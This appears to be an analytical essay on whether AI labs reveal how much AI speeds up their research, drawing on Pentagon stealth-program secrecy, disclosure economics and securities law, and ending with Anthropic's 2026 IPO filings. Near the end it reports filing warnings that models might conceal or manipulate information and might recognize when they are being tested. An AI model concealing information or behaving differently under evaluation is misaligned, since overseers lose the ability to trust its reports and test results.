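The figures up to 2025 come from *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table kept by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). For 2026, the national figure comes from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, and the military figure comes from Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), which uses the administration's current name for the Defense Department. The 2027 requests are in ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year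 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

Outsiders can learn little about any particular program from these totals. The military request for 2027 is about 49% larger than the request for 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The department says the sum follows the secretary's strategic priorities. The increase may come from one large new program or from growth in several existing ones.

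The department also says that publishing its intelligence total does not endanger any classified activity. In the 1980s it warned that budget totals could help an enemy, but that warning applies better to the total for a single field of research. The published intelligence totals give reason to doubt that officials need to hide every large sum.

### The F-117

The F-117 grew out of published theory. A Soviet engineer, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had worked out how to calculate the way edges scatter radar waves. In the late 1960s, engineers at the aircraft company Northrop used English translations of Soviet technical journals and applied his method to aircraft shapes. Northrop's work was not classified, according to Collier, and the Air Force made it available to Lockheed, a competitor.

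Officials began to guard the research closely in 1977, as it was leading to an aircraft. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, insisted on the strictest classification. According to Collier, only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programs. They led the armed services and defense appropriations panels, so they included the members with the most influence over funding.

| Date | What happened | What officials hid, and from whom |
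|---|---|---|
| December 1977 | Lockheed first flew Have Blue, a small aircraft built to test the idea | Its existence, from the public, rivals and nearly all of Congress |
| 1978 | The Air Force decided to produce a combat aircraft | The decision, from the public, rivals and nearly all of Congress |
| June 1981 | The F-117 first flew | Its existence, from the public, rivals and nearly all of Congress, although the government had by then admitted to stealth research |
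| October 1983 | The F-117 entered service | Its existence and readiness for combat, from the public and rivals |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft and released one photograph | Its cost, full shape and performance, from the public and rivals |
| April 1990 | The Pentagon released the cost and more photographs | Its speed, range, payload and visibility to radar, from the public and rivals |

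Outside Congress, parts of the secret came out long before the official dates. Lockheed built two Have Blue aircraft and lost both. The Wall Street Journal reported that a local newspaper had identified a Lockheed pilot who was hospitalized after a crash in Nevada, but reporters who followed up found that the accident report was classified. By September 1985 the Journal was describing widely published speculation that Lockheed was building stealth fighters in Burbank, California, and flying them out at night inside large transport planes. Bill Sweetman, a journalist specializing in stealth, told the paper that the fighters were in individual hangars on a corner of Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and that the Russians could presumably watch them fly.

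But the same article described stealth fighters and bombers as "nearing the production stage", when the F-117 had already been in service for almost two years. The reporters had good sources and had worked out that the aircraft existed, who made it and roughly where it was, but they seem to have underestimated how far along it was. Of the four things a project can hide, officials probably hid the F-117's rate of progress best from the press.

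Officials also kept the F-117's shape secret. Many reporters called the aircraft the F-19. When the Pentagon released a single photograph of it in 1988, aviation experts contended that officials had chosen the picture to disguise the dimensions of the swept-back aircraft, according to *Stealth Tab*, a 1990 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

That story gives the cost as $6.26 billion to develop and build 59 aircraft, or $106.2 million each including development. Three of the 59 had crashed and two were still under construction, which left 54 in operation. The Pentagon refused to explain the crashes.

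The F-117's $6.26 billion, spread over the twelve years from 1978 to 1990, averages about half a billion dollars a year. The 1985 defense plan was $302 billion, so the F-117 took, very roughly, less than 0.2 percent of it. An amount that small would have been easy to hide among the other gaps. The stealth bomber was much harder to hide, because in 1981 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* had valued the work on it at $21.9 billion.

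Some of the F-117's cost probably paid for the secrecy itself. Ben Rich, who ran Skunk Works, the Lockheed division that built the aircraft, wrote that classification adds up to 25% to a manufacturer's costs, according to the Secrecy & Government Bulletin. But Willis Hawkins, another senior Lockheed figure, told the Wall Street Journal that Skunk Works generally did its work for 25% less than other Lockheed programs because secret work involved less red tape. Both could be right if small teams with little paperwork saved more than guards and clearances cost. Hawkins conceded that the secrecy made his claim impossible to check.

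### When officials gave secrets up

In 1978 Perry asked Schemmer, the *Armed Forces Journal* editor, to drop a major article about stealth. Schemmer agreed because he believed the story could gravely damage national security. Two years later, Perry amazed him by volunteering an on-the-record interview on the subject. Shortly afterward, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told a press conference that the United States was working on aircraft that radar could not detect.

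Officials in President Jimmy Carter's administration said that leaks had forced them to make the announcement, and that they had released little about the technology. Critics suspected political motives, because Carter was running for reelection and his controversial decision to cancel the B-1 bomber would be much easier to defend if something more advanced was on the way. Schemmer, who supported black programs in general, thought the announcement had harmed security far more than his article would have. Leaks may well have been part of the reason, but they don't explain why the Pentagon stopped trying to suppress stories and began offering interviews.

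The next administration opened secret programs for a reason more closely tied to funding. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", needed a great deal of new money and the help of scientists outside government. According to the Wall Street Journal, the initiative opened many formerly black programs, at least temporarily, as part of Reagan's drive to win public and scientific support.

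Reagan's officials were much less open about the B-2, which already had its funding. They said very little beyond confirming in 1981, after a halt in stock trading, that Northrop was the main contractor. *Time*'s "Keeping Programs in the Black" joked that the bomber's budget was nearly invisible even to the members of Congress who had to approve it.

Members of Congress responded by threatening the program's funding. In 1985 Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma sponsored an amendment that would have barred spending on the bomber's production until Congress received a report on its total cost. Senator John Glenn, a former military pilot, warned Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that secrecy about the cost was "eroding congressional support for the program". In 1986 Aspin and the senior Republican on his committee, Bill Dickinson, asked Weinberger for the program's most basic numbers. Both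 men accepted that some programs had to be secret, but argued that year that the Pentagon could declassify 70% of special access funding without harm. Weinberger released some figures because, according to Collier, he expected to have to eventually.

The Air Force's first public estimate for the bomber followed in December 1988, and six months later it rose to $532 million per aircraft. The Associated Press reported that many in Congress felt "sticker shock". According to Collier, the government eventually cut its order to 20 bombers for a total of $44.7 billion, or more than $2 billion each. The published cost probably contributed to the cut, but the Cold War was also ending, and Congress might have bought fewer bombers even at a low price.

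The Pentagon released the F-117's cost in April 1990 in response to pressure to disclose more about its secret programs. The Associated Press reported that the B-2 figures had increased this pressure, and that Pentagon officials hoped publicity about the F-117 would increase support for the black budget. The F-117 was a good example for this purpose because it cost about a fifth as much per aircraft as the B-2 and had already flown in combat, during the invasion of Panama in December 1989.

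Officials who depend on appropriations also disclose programs when they need support or think their money is at risk. The B-2 and the missile defense program therefore don't fit well with the claim about AI labs, which contrasts investors who demand evidence with legislators who accept silence. The contrast is stronger on timing. The F-117 had been in service for more than six years when the Pentagon released its cost, and the eight legislators who knew about stealth had supported the program throughout. Officials eventually disclosed mostly that a program existed and what it cost, along with enough detail to make it look worthwhile. They withheld information about performance, which would have shown a rival how good the technology was.

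Congress declined to fund more F-117s even after the program became public. In 1991 Senator Sam Nunn persuaded the House and Senate armed services committees to agree to build four more, but the conference committee that settled the final appropriations bill left out the $560 million to restart production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Fighter Funding Gets Shot Down*. The Air Force had opposed the purchase because it considered the technology ten years old. The conference committee did not debate the matter in its meeting, and its published report gave the figures without mentioning the decision.

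## Why companies that need investors tend to reveal good news

Members of Congress had to threaten the B-2 bomber's funding before the Pentagon published the plane's cost. Economists have an argument, called unraveling, that a company selling shares needs no such threat because investors will pay too little for its shares if it keeps quiet.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why sellers reveal good news with an example about boxes of apples. A box can hold 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box without a label must be empty, because a seller with even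 three apples would have mentioned them. Since buyers can work out the number anyway, the seller may as well write it on the label.

Suppose companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors can't tell the companies apart unless they publish their results. If only the companies worth more than 80 publish, the silent ones are worth 40 on average, so investors pay 40 for each. Every silent company worth more than 40 would then gain by publishing. Once those have published, the silent ones are worth 20 on average, and the companies worth between 20 and 40 have the same reason to publish. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

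Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. The buyer in the model shows "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. If investors treated AI labs this way, they would assume that a lab that said nothing about acceleration had none, so any lab that had some would disclose it.

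### What investors would have to check

Grossman assumed that buyers could verify a statement after the sale at almost no cost, for example by counting apples or weighing a diamond. He contrasted this with a doctor who tells a patient, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is hard to verify because it is unclear what "best" means. A lab's claim about how much AI has accelerated its work is closer to the doctor's claim, because it depends on the lab's own estimate of how fast it would have gone without AI. Investors can check only the figures behind the claim, such as test scores and the computation used to reach them.

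Grossman thought warranties could get around the problem. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is made, but they can see whether it breaks down. A full warranty therefore stands in for a description of quality, and buyers distrust a seller who offers less. Similarly, a lab could take money in installments that investors release when the lab reaches a stated test score by a stated date. A lab that expected to speed up would accept earlier dates than one that didn't, so investors would learn about its speed without learning its source.

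Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. In one equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody gains by changing behavior, the salesman reports his best few facts and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Investors in a two-hour meeting are in a similar position. A lab with 200 internal measurements might show them five, and would include research speed only if it looked better than revenue or test scores.

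### Adding a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, added a fixed cost of speaking. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the resulting rule. If a company is worth v and disclosure costs it c, it reveals its value when

v − c ≥ the average value of the silent companies

In the earlier example of companies worth between 0 and 100, let T be the lowest value that a company will reveal. The silent companies are spread evenly between 0 and T, so they are worth T/2 on average. A company worth exactly T does equally well whether it reveals its value or stays silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

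| Disclosure cost (c) | Companies that reveal their value | What investors pay for a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Those worth 20 or more | 10 |
| 30 | Those worth 60 or more | 30 |
| 50 or more | None | 50 |

If disclosure costs 30, a company worth 70 nets 40 by disclosing its value and would get only 30 by staying silent, so it discloses. A company worth 50 would net only 20 by disclosing, so it stays silent and accepts a price of 30. Investors pay the right price for silent companies on average, but almost every one of those companies is worth more or less than 30.

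The cost c matters only relative to how uncertain investors are about a company's value. A cost of 50 is half of what the best company is worth, but the same cost can keep much more valuable companies silent. Suppose investors have seen a lab's revenue, customers and models, and are sure that it is worth between 900 and 1,000, with the remaining uncertainty due to acceleration. A cost of 50 is then about 5% of the lab's value, and it still keeps every such lab silent. The more a lab can prove by other means, the less it gains by revealing its acceleration.

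Uncertainty inside the lab has a similar effect. Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* later showed, according to Richarson (2001), that companies disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information does them more harm. A lab that can say only that AI has made its research between 1.1 and 2 times as fast has less to gain by saying so than a lab with a precise figure.

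Disclosure can also leave companies worse off on average. With no disclosure, the average company in the example sells for 50. If disclosure costs 10, four-fifths of the companies disclose and pay it, which lowers the average to 42. Smith notes that a company would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. That promise would be hard to keep, since a company with good news gains by breaking it.

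### What makes acceleration costly to reveal

Smith thinks the most important condition may be whether a company's good news is good or bad for its competitors. Good news about demand for a product they all sell encourages competitors to expand, so the company has a reason to hide it. News of the company's own significant technical progress can discourage competitors, which gives it a strong reason to publish.

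Announcing acceleration could either discourage rivals or help them. If a lab's speed comes from something only it has, the announcement might persuade weaker rivals to give up. If it comes from a way of using AI systems that any lab with similar models could copy, rivals would learn from the announcement that the method works and is worth looking for. The labs are close enough in ability that copying seems the bigger risk, though a lab with a long lead might disagree.

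Disclosure can also attract new competitors. Smith describes a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which a company discloses fully if a newcomer would probably enter its market anyway, but may keep quiet if the newcomer's decision depends on what the company reveals. AI labs already have rich and determined competitors, so this risk may be low for them.

Regulators could add much more to the harm a lab risks by revealing good news. A modest speed-up is unlikely to alarm a government, but a lab that said its research had become five times as fast might face new rules or a demand to slow down. So the harm probably grows with the size of the news. Smith describes another 1990 model, by Alfred Wagenhofer, in which an outsider can harm the company and is more likely to do so when the news is better. In some of the model's outcomes, the company reveals only moderate values.

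In the example, suppose that any company worth more than 70 would attract so much regulation by revealing its value that it stays silent. The silent group now includes the best companies as well as poor ones, so investors pay about 47 for a silent company. Companies worth between 47 and 70 reveal their values, and the rest stay silent.

If disclosure costs work like this for labs, investors could not safely assume that a silent lab has bad news. Labs might talk freely about modest acceleration but say less as it grew, which is when outsiders would most want to know about it.

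### When investors doubt that the company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts when disclosing them would not affect their companies' future earnings. His best-known answer is that investors may be unsure whether the managers know anything. A manager with no information can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay quiet and appear to have no information.

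Suppose that one company in five doesn't know its own value, and that disclosing it costs nothing. Smith's equations then give a threshold of about 31. Of every 100 companies, 20 don't know their value and are worth 50 on average, while about 25 know they are worth less than 31 and keep quiet. Investors can't tell these two silent groups apart, so they pay about 31 for any silent company.

Investors' doubt about whether a company knows its own value lets companies hide bad and middling news, since the threshold for disclosure always stays below the average value of 50. This doubt alone would not lead a lab to hide strong acceleration, but it helps a lab hide more when disclosure also has a cost. If one company in five is ignorant of its value and disclosure costs 10, companies worth up to about 42 stay silent, compared with 20 when investors are sure that every company knows its value.

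Smith thinks the idea fits drug companies well, because investors can't tell when a trial result has arrived, but fits earnings forecasts less well, because a company surely knows something about its own earnings. AI acceleration of research is somewhere between the two. A lab knows how much code its AI systems write, but it could honestly say that it has no reliable estimate of their effect on research speed.

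Managers may also break their silence because of outside news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988), a later version of the same theory, describes managers who withhold information until investors learn bad news on their own, then reveal it to show that things are not as bad as feared. A lab might do the same after a rival released a better model and investors began to think the lab had fallen behind.

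### Telling investors tells rivals

A lab's investors and rivals often learn from the same announcement. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980) studies a company that issues new shares to pay for an investment whose prospects only it knows. The company can't explain the opportunity to investors without also explaining it to competitors, but if investors don't understand it, the company has to sell the shares for less than they are worth. The full paper (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) applies the idea to companies in a research race, where whatever a company reveals can help a rival innovate sooner.

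Whether a company reveals good news depends partly on how much money it needs. Suppose a lab and a rival are working on the same invention, which is worth $100 billion to a company that succeeds alone and nothing if both succeed. The lab has a 60% chance of success and the rival 30%, so the lab has a 42% chance of succeeding alone and is worth $42 billion. If it announces what it has found, the rival's chance rises to 40% and the lab's value falls to $36 billion. Investors who hear nothing think the lab is worth $20 billion. All these values include the new money.

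| Money raised | Owners' stake if the lab keeps quiet | Owners' stake if it announces |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $37.8 billion | $34 billion |
| $10 billion | $21 billion | $26 billion |

The owners can raise $2 billion quietly by selling a tenth of the lab at the low price, which costs them less than helping the rival would. Raising $10 billion that way would mean selling half of it, so they are better off announcing the good news. AI labs raise very large sums, which is the best reason to expect them to reveal it. But a lab that can pay its bills for a long time without new money can sell a few shares at a time and reveal less.

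The lab need not reveal everything. Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, explain that in Bhattacharya and Ritter's model a company publishes part of its knowledge to raise money more cheaply, and competitors benefit from that part. They give examples of partial disclosure, such as an inventor who demonstrates a prototype at a trade show without full documentation, or an entrepreneur who leaves important details out of a pitch to venture capitalists.

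In Anton and Yao's model, a seller can offer a bond, money that it loses if the idea fails. A seller that offers a smaller bond has to reveal more of the idea to convince buyers, and earns less from the rest. A lab that can put its own money at risk therefore needs to reveal less than a poor one.

AI research suits partial disclosure. A lab can publish test scores, or let investors try an unreleased model, without explaining how it trained the model. Investors convinced by the model may not ask whether AI systems did much of the research. Research speedups from AI are harder to disclose safely because they are partly a result and partly a method. A lab can say that it now improves its models twice as fast without revealing how, but a rival that learns where the speed came from has a good idea of where to look.

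CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025) notes that financial disclosure can show a company's efficiency, strategy and commitment to innovation. A lab that reported in its accounts a sudden shift of computing power from customers to its own research would give rivals a hint that the research was accelerating, whatever the lab said about it.

### Briefing investors in private

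Bhattacharya and Ritter's problem gets much smaller if a company can inform investors without telling everyone else. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) point out in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that research on disclosure has neglected whom companies tell, and that companies may inform a limited group of investors privately. In a private round, a confidentiality agreement lets a lab show investors internal figures that it would not publish.

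Suppose a public announcement would cost a company 30, while showing the same information to a few investors under an agreement would cost 10. A company worth 40 would not make the announcement, because the threshold at that cost is 60, but it would give the private briefing. Investors could get all the proof they wanted while outsiders learned nothing. The claim about AI labs assumes that persuading investors means informing the public, and private briefings remove that step. They may also explain how some labs have raised large sums without public proof.

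Confidentiality agreements give imperfect protection, though. Anton and Yao note that sellers of ideas sometimes have to give up legal protection before buyers will listen. They also studied sellers who privately disclose an idea to a buyer who could use it, and found that the seller gets paid because it can threaten to make the idea public. If the threat is weak, the buyer has more reason to take the idea and pay little. Most investors in an AI lab couldn't use what they saw to build a rival model, but Google could.

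A secret is also more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person briefed had a 1% chance of leaking, a secret shared with eight people would have about an 8% chance of getting out, and one shared with 50 about a 39% chance. The 1% rate is invented, and real leaks are not independent, but a company that raises money from dozens of funds runs a higher risk of a leak than one with three backers. Reporters saw Anthropic's prospectus weeks before the public did.

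Outsiders may also learn the price investors pay. If a lab's valuation doubles in a private round, competitors can guess that investors saw something impressive, but they can't tell whether the increase came from acceleration, a large contract or enthusiasm.

Private briefings weaken the claim that companies reveal good news to attract investors a good deal, mostly for a lab that needs money from a few patient backers. They are less useful for keeping secrets when a lab needs more than private investors will supply and has to sell shares to the public, because it can't ask millions of possible buyers to sign a confidentiality agreement.

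### Why a legislator is different

Milgrom meant his model to cover regulators as well as customers, and in some ways it fits legislators too. Representative Engel reacted to the Army's silence about Oak Ridge much as Milgrom's buyer would, by suspecting waste. Senator Glenn thought that secrecy about the B-2's cost was reducing support for the plane.

When a company keeps quiet about good news, investors pay less for each share and the owners lose money that day. Legislators don't set a price, so if the admiral in charge of Heron, the hypothetical submarine finder, waits ten months to report a breakthrough, the navy still gets its $400 million. Congress can cut or refuse the money, but those are blunt responses, and members are unlikely to use them on a program that seems to be going well.

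Telling legislators also does officials little harm. The Pentagon could brief eight legislators, none of whom would use the information to build a competing bomber. By Verrecchia's reasoning, officials with so little to lose from disclosure should tell those eight almost everything, including bad news. Officials have not always done so, as Groves's dealings with congressional leaders show. The theory of unraveling assumes that listeners know what the speaker could have told them, and those leaders did not.

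A lab inside a large company is in a similar position, because it can easily share news with its parent company, which doesn't set a share price for the lab.

### When the good news is false

All these models rule out lying. Grossman did so to find out what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against fraud. Real companies sometimes lie about AI, and the SEC has brought cases against several of them.

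In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about how they used AI. They paid $400,000 between them, without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with deceiving investors who had put in more than $42 million. According to the indictment, Saniger told them that AI completed customers' purchases, but the app's real automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

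Those claims were about what a product did, so investigators could check them by looking at the product or its staff. A false claim about acceleration would be much harder to disprove. A lab could take a true figure for how much code its AI wrote, present it as a tripling of research speed, and defend the estimate as a matter of judgment.

Exaggeration can also lead honest labs to stay silent. In the example where disclosure costs 30 and silent companies sell for 30, a company worth 80 would normally reveal its value and net 50. If investors suspect that half of the companies claiming to be worth 80 are really worth 20, they will pay only 50 for any of them. The honest company would then net 20 by disclosing, less than the 30 it would get by staying silent. If many labs boast about acceleration, outsiders could therefore learn little from their claims.

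Theranos, a blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, hid the limits of its technology from investors. In 2018 the SEC charged that the company had raised more than $700 million through fraud. Theranos had told investors that its small analyzer could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to the SEC, the analyzer could complete only a small number of tests, and the company ran the great majority of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes also told investors that the company would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but its revenue that year was little more than $100,000. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

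Investors who followed Grossman's advice would have assumed the worst about anything Theranos didn't show them. Many investors instead accepted its explanations, and some saw false evidence. At her trial, Holmes admitted that she had added the logo of the drug company Pfizer to a report Theranos gave investors. She also testified that the company kept quiet about using other manufacturers' machines because its changes to them were trade secrets.

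Theranos's trade-secret defense worked because it was plausible. When investors believe a company has good reasons to keep quiet, they stop treating silence as bad news, even if the company has nothing to show. An AI lab has far better reasons than Theranos had to protect its methods, so its investors could easily accept "we can't tell you how fast this is going" whether or not the lab was speeding up.

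## What securities law makes an AI company tell its shareholders

Theranos never offered its shares to the public, so its investors never received a prospectus. Fraud law barred Holmes from lying to them but didn't require her to address any particular subject. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must cover certain subjects in its filings. Anthropic took on that duty in 2026 and said in one filing that it expected AI to double the pace of its progress.

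### What a prospectus has to cover

Regulation S-K, an SEC rulebook, sets out what a prospectus must contain. Under Item 105, a company must describe the risk factors that make its shares a speculative or risky purchase. If the description runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Under Item 303, managers must describe any trend they know of that is reasonably likely to have a material effect, good or bad, on revenue or income.

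Acceleration could come under either item. A company could list it as a risk factor if it poses a danger, for instance because models might improve faster than the company can test them. It could also report acceleration as a trend, even a favorable one, but only so far as it affects the company's finances.

Suppose a lab's research doubles in speed in April, and the first model to benefit will go on sale the following January. In June the managers know about the speed-up but can't be sure it will raise revenue, since a rival may release something better first. Under SEC guidance from 1989, they must assume the trend will continue unless they can conclude that it is not reasonably likely to. They must then disclose it unless they conclude that it is not reasonably likely to have a material effect.

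Item 303 applies only to trends that managers know about. A lab that has never measured its research speed therefore has less to report than one that measures it every week, which gives labs a slight incentive not to measure it.

Both items cover only material facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court explained how to judge whether an uncertain event is material. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was holding merger talks when it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger became public sued because they had sold at too low a price. The Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on how likely it is and how large it would be for the company as a whole.

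Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and its managers see a one-in-five chance that AI will double its research speed within a year, which would add $300 billion to its value. That chance is worth about $60 billion, or 6% of the company, and investors would surely want to know about it. If the lab belonged to a parent worth $5 trillion, the chance would be worth only 1.2% of the parent, and the parent's lawyers could argue that it was immaterial. Courts don't judge materiality this mechanically, and the SEC's staff has warned companies since 1999 not to rely on a fixed percentage, but a lab inside a giant company still has more room to stay silent.

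### Lies, half-truths and silence

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly registered shares can sue if the registration statement, the filing that includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to show that anyone meant to mislead them. The company has few defenses. Its directors and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability only by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have their own reason to want bad news included.

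For later reports, investors mostly have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, and must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court made it hard to sue a company under this rule for staying silent. Macquarie owned terminals that stored high-sulfur fuel oil, among other things. A United Nations agency had adopted a limit that would sharply reduce ships' use of that fuel from 2020, and Macquarie didn't discuss it with investors. When it later announced a drop in its storage business, its share price fell by about 41%.

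The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over silence alone, even where Item 303 required the company to disclose the information. The omission must have turned something the company said into a half-truth. The court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

| Where the company speaks | Can investors sue over a lie or half-truth? | Can they sue over silence on a subject the rules required? |
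|---|---|---|
| Prospectus for a public sale | Yes, without proving intent | Yes |
| Quarterly and annual reports | Yes, if they prove intent or recklessness | Generally no, though the SEC can act |
| Private fundraising | Yes, if they prove intent or recklessness | The rules require much less |

A risk factor can also be a half-truth. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders pursue such a claim against Facebook. The company had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, according to the shareholders, it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding it. A San Francisco lab that knows its research has sped up risks a similar claim if it tells shareholders only that this might happen.

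Shareholder lawsuits punish hidden bad news much more than hidden good news. Suppose a lab sells shares at $75 while concealing that its research has doubled in speed, and the price rises to $100 when the news comes out. The buyers have no loss to sue over, but the people who sold at $75 do. The shareholders who sued in *Basic* had also sold before good news came out, but Basic had lied. Sellers would have a weak case against a lab that had only kept quiet, unless the lab or its executives had been buying their shares in the meantime.

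But acceleration is dangerous as well as valuable. If undisclosed acceleration led to an accident or a government order to stop, the buyers would lose money and could sue under Section 11. A lab's lawyers therefore have good reason to insist on disclosing acceleration as a risk, even if its managers would rather hide it from rivals.

### Whom a company may tell first

Before going public, a lab can prove its progress to investors under a confidentiality agreement. Once it is listed, Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") makes this harder. Since 2000 the rule has barred listed companies from giving material news to investment professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, without publishing it at the same time. If an executive discloses such news by accident, the company usually has to publish it within a day.

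The rule has an exception for people who agree to keep the news confidential. Such investors generally can't trade until the news is out, so a fund manager may refuse to hear it. A backer with no plans to sell would mind that restriction much less. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary communications with customers, suppliers, government officials or reporters. A listed lab can therefore still brief Amazon, for example, but it can no longer privately show its internal measurements to dozens of funds.

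No rule requires a company to publish its trade secrets as such. It must file its important contracts, but it can black out terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential. A separate rule covers information the government has classified. A company can't use the contract exception to withhold a material fact that the rules require it to disclose. In principle, a lab can keep its training methods secret while disclosing a trend that results from them.

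### Anthropic's filings

The SEC lets companies submit drafts privately so its staff can ask questions before the public sees them. Anthropic announced its first draft on June 1, 2026, in a notice that left out the number of shares and the price. Five amended drafts followed, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describe a copy of the filing that leaked to Reuters in late September. They counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in its 261-page main body, and 48 pages describing the business. Anthropic warned that its models might "conceal or manipulate information", and that it is harder to assess the safety of models that can recognize a test. It also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires continuous, overlapping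 releases. The Reuters article covers the dangers of Anthropic's models in some detail, but not how fast its research was going.

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from it that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the paragraph on acceleration in Anthropic's October filing with the same paragraph in two later amendments. Anthropic first warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already happened.

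The change matches the problem in the Facebook case, where the company described an event that had already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic's lawyers may have noticed the problem themselves, or the SEC's staff may have raised it. National Law Review points out that companies often revise their filings in response to staff comments, but that outsiders can't attribute every change to them. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after a review ends, which could show whether the staff prompted the change.

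In the same amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous AI. Zinner explains that a company can meet the threshold with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A company can also meet it if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the earlier pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

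The prospectus warning that CBS News described gave no figure for speed, but this threshold does. The threshold isn't quite the same as an acceleration of 2, because part of the doubling may come from new staff and chips.

Anthropic told investors that a doubling might be close, but it qualified the statement heavily. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that the company had not designated any existing model as past the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Anthropic said it had sometimes failed to recognize earlier accelerations promptly and might do so again. It also did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

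In the second amendment, on November 10, eight days later, Anthropic went from describing a possibility to stating that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not based this on what it had observed from current models. The amendment also dropped the line about not having designated any current model. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which relays Gizmodo, describes the same change.

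The day before, Anthropic had published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its new Claude Mythos 5.2. The company wrote there that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have gotten a quite different impression.

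Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. This may be partly because the SEC can treat what a company publishes outside the prospectus while selling shares as an improper sales pitch. That can't be the whole explanation, since the system card and many other statements came out in the same months.

Section 11 probably helped to make the finding public so quickly. Liability under it depends on whether a registration statement was accurate when it took effect, just before the shares went on sale. If Anthropic had made its determination and left "may imminently meet" in place, it would have sold shares using a registration statement it knew was out of date. If it decided after November 2, the public waited eight days at most, whereas under the special access rules even congressional committees could wait most of a year.

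That same week, on November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of acceleration at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had already crossed its threshold. METR's publication made it less risky for Anthropic to disclose that it agreed, and riskier to publish a prospectus that seemed to lag behind an outsider's findings.

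The November 10 amendment also gave the price range, $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, so the roadshow could start on November 10 at the earliest. Investors therefore learned of the finding and the price range on the same day, nine days before trading was due to begin on November 19.

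### What the filings left out

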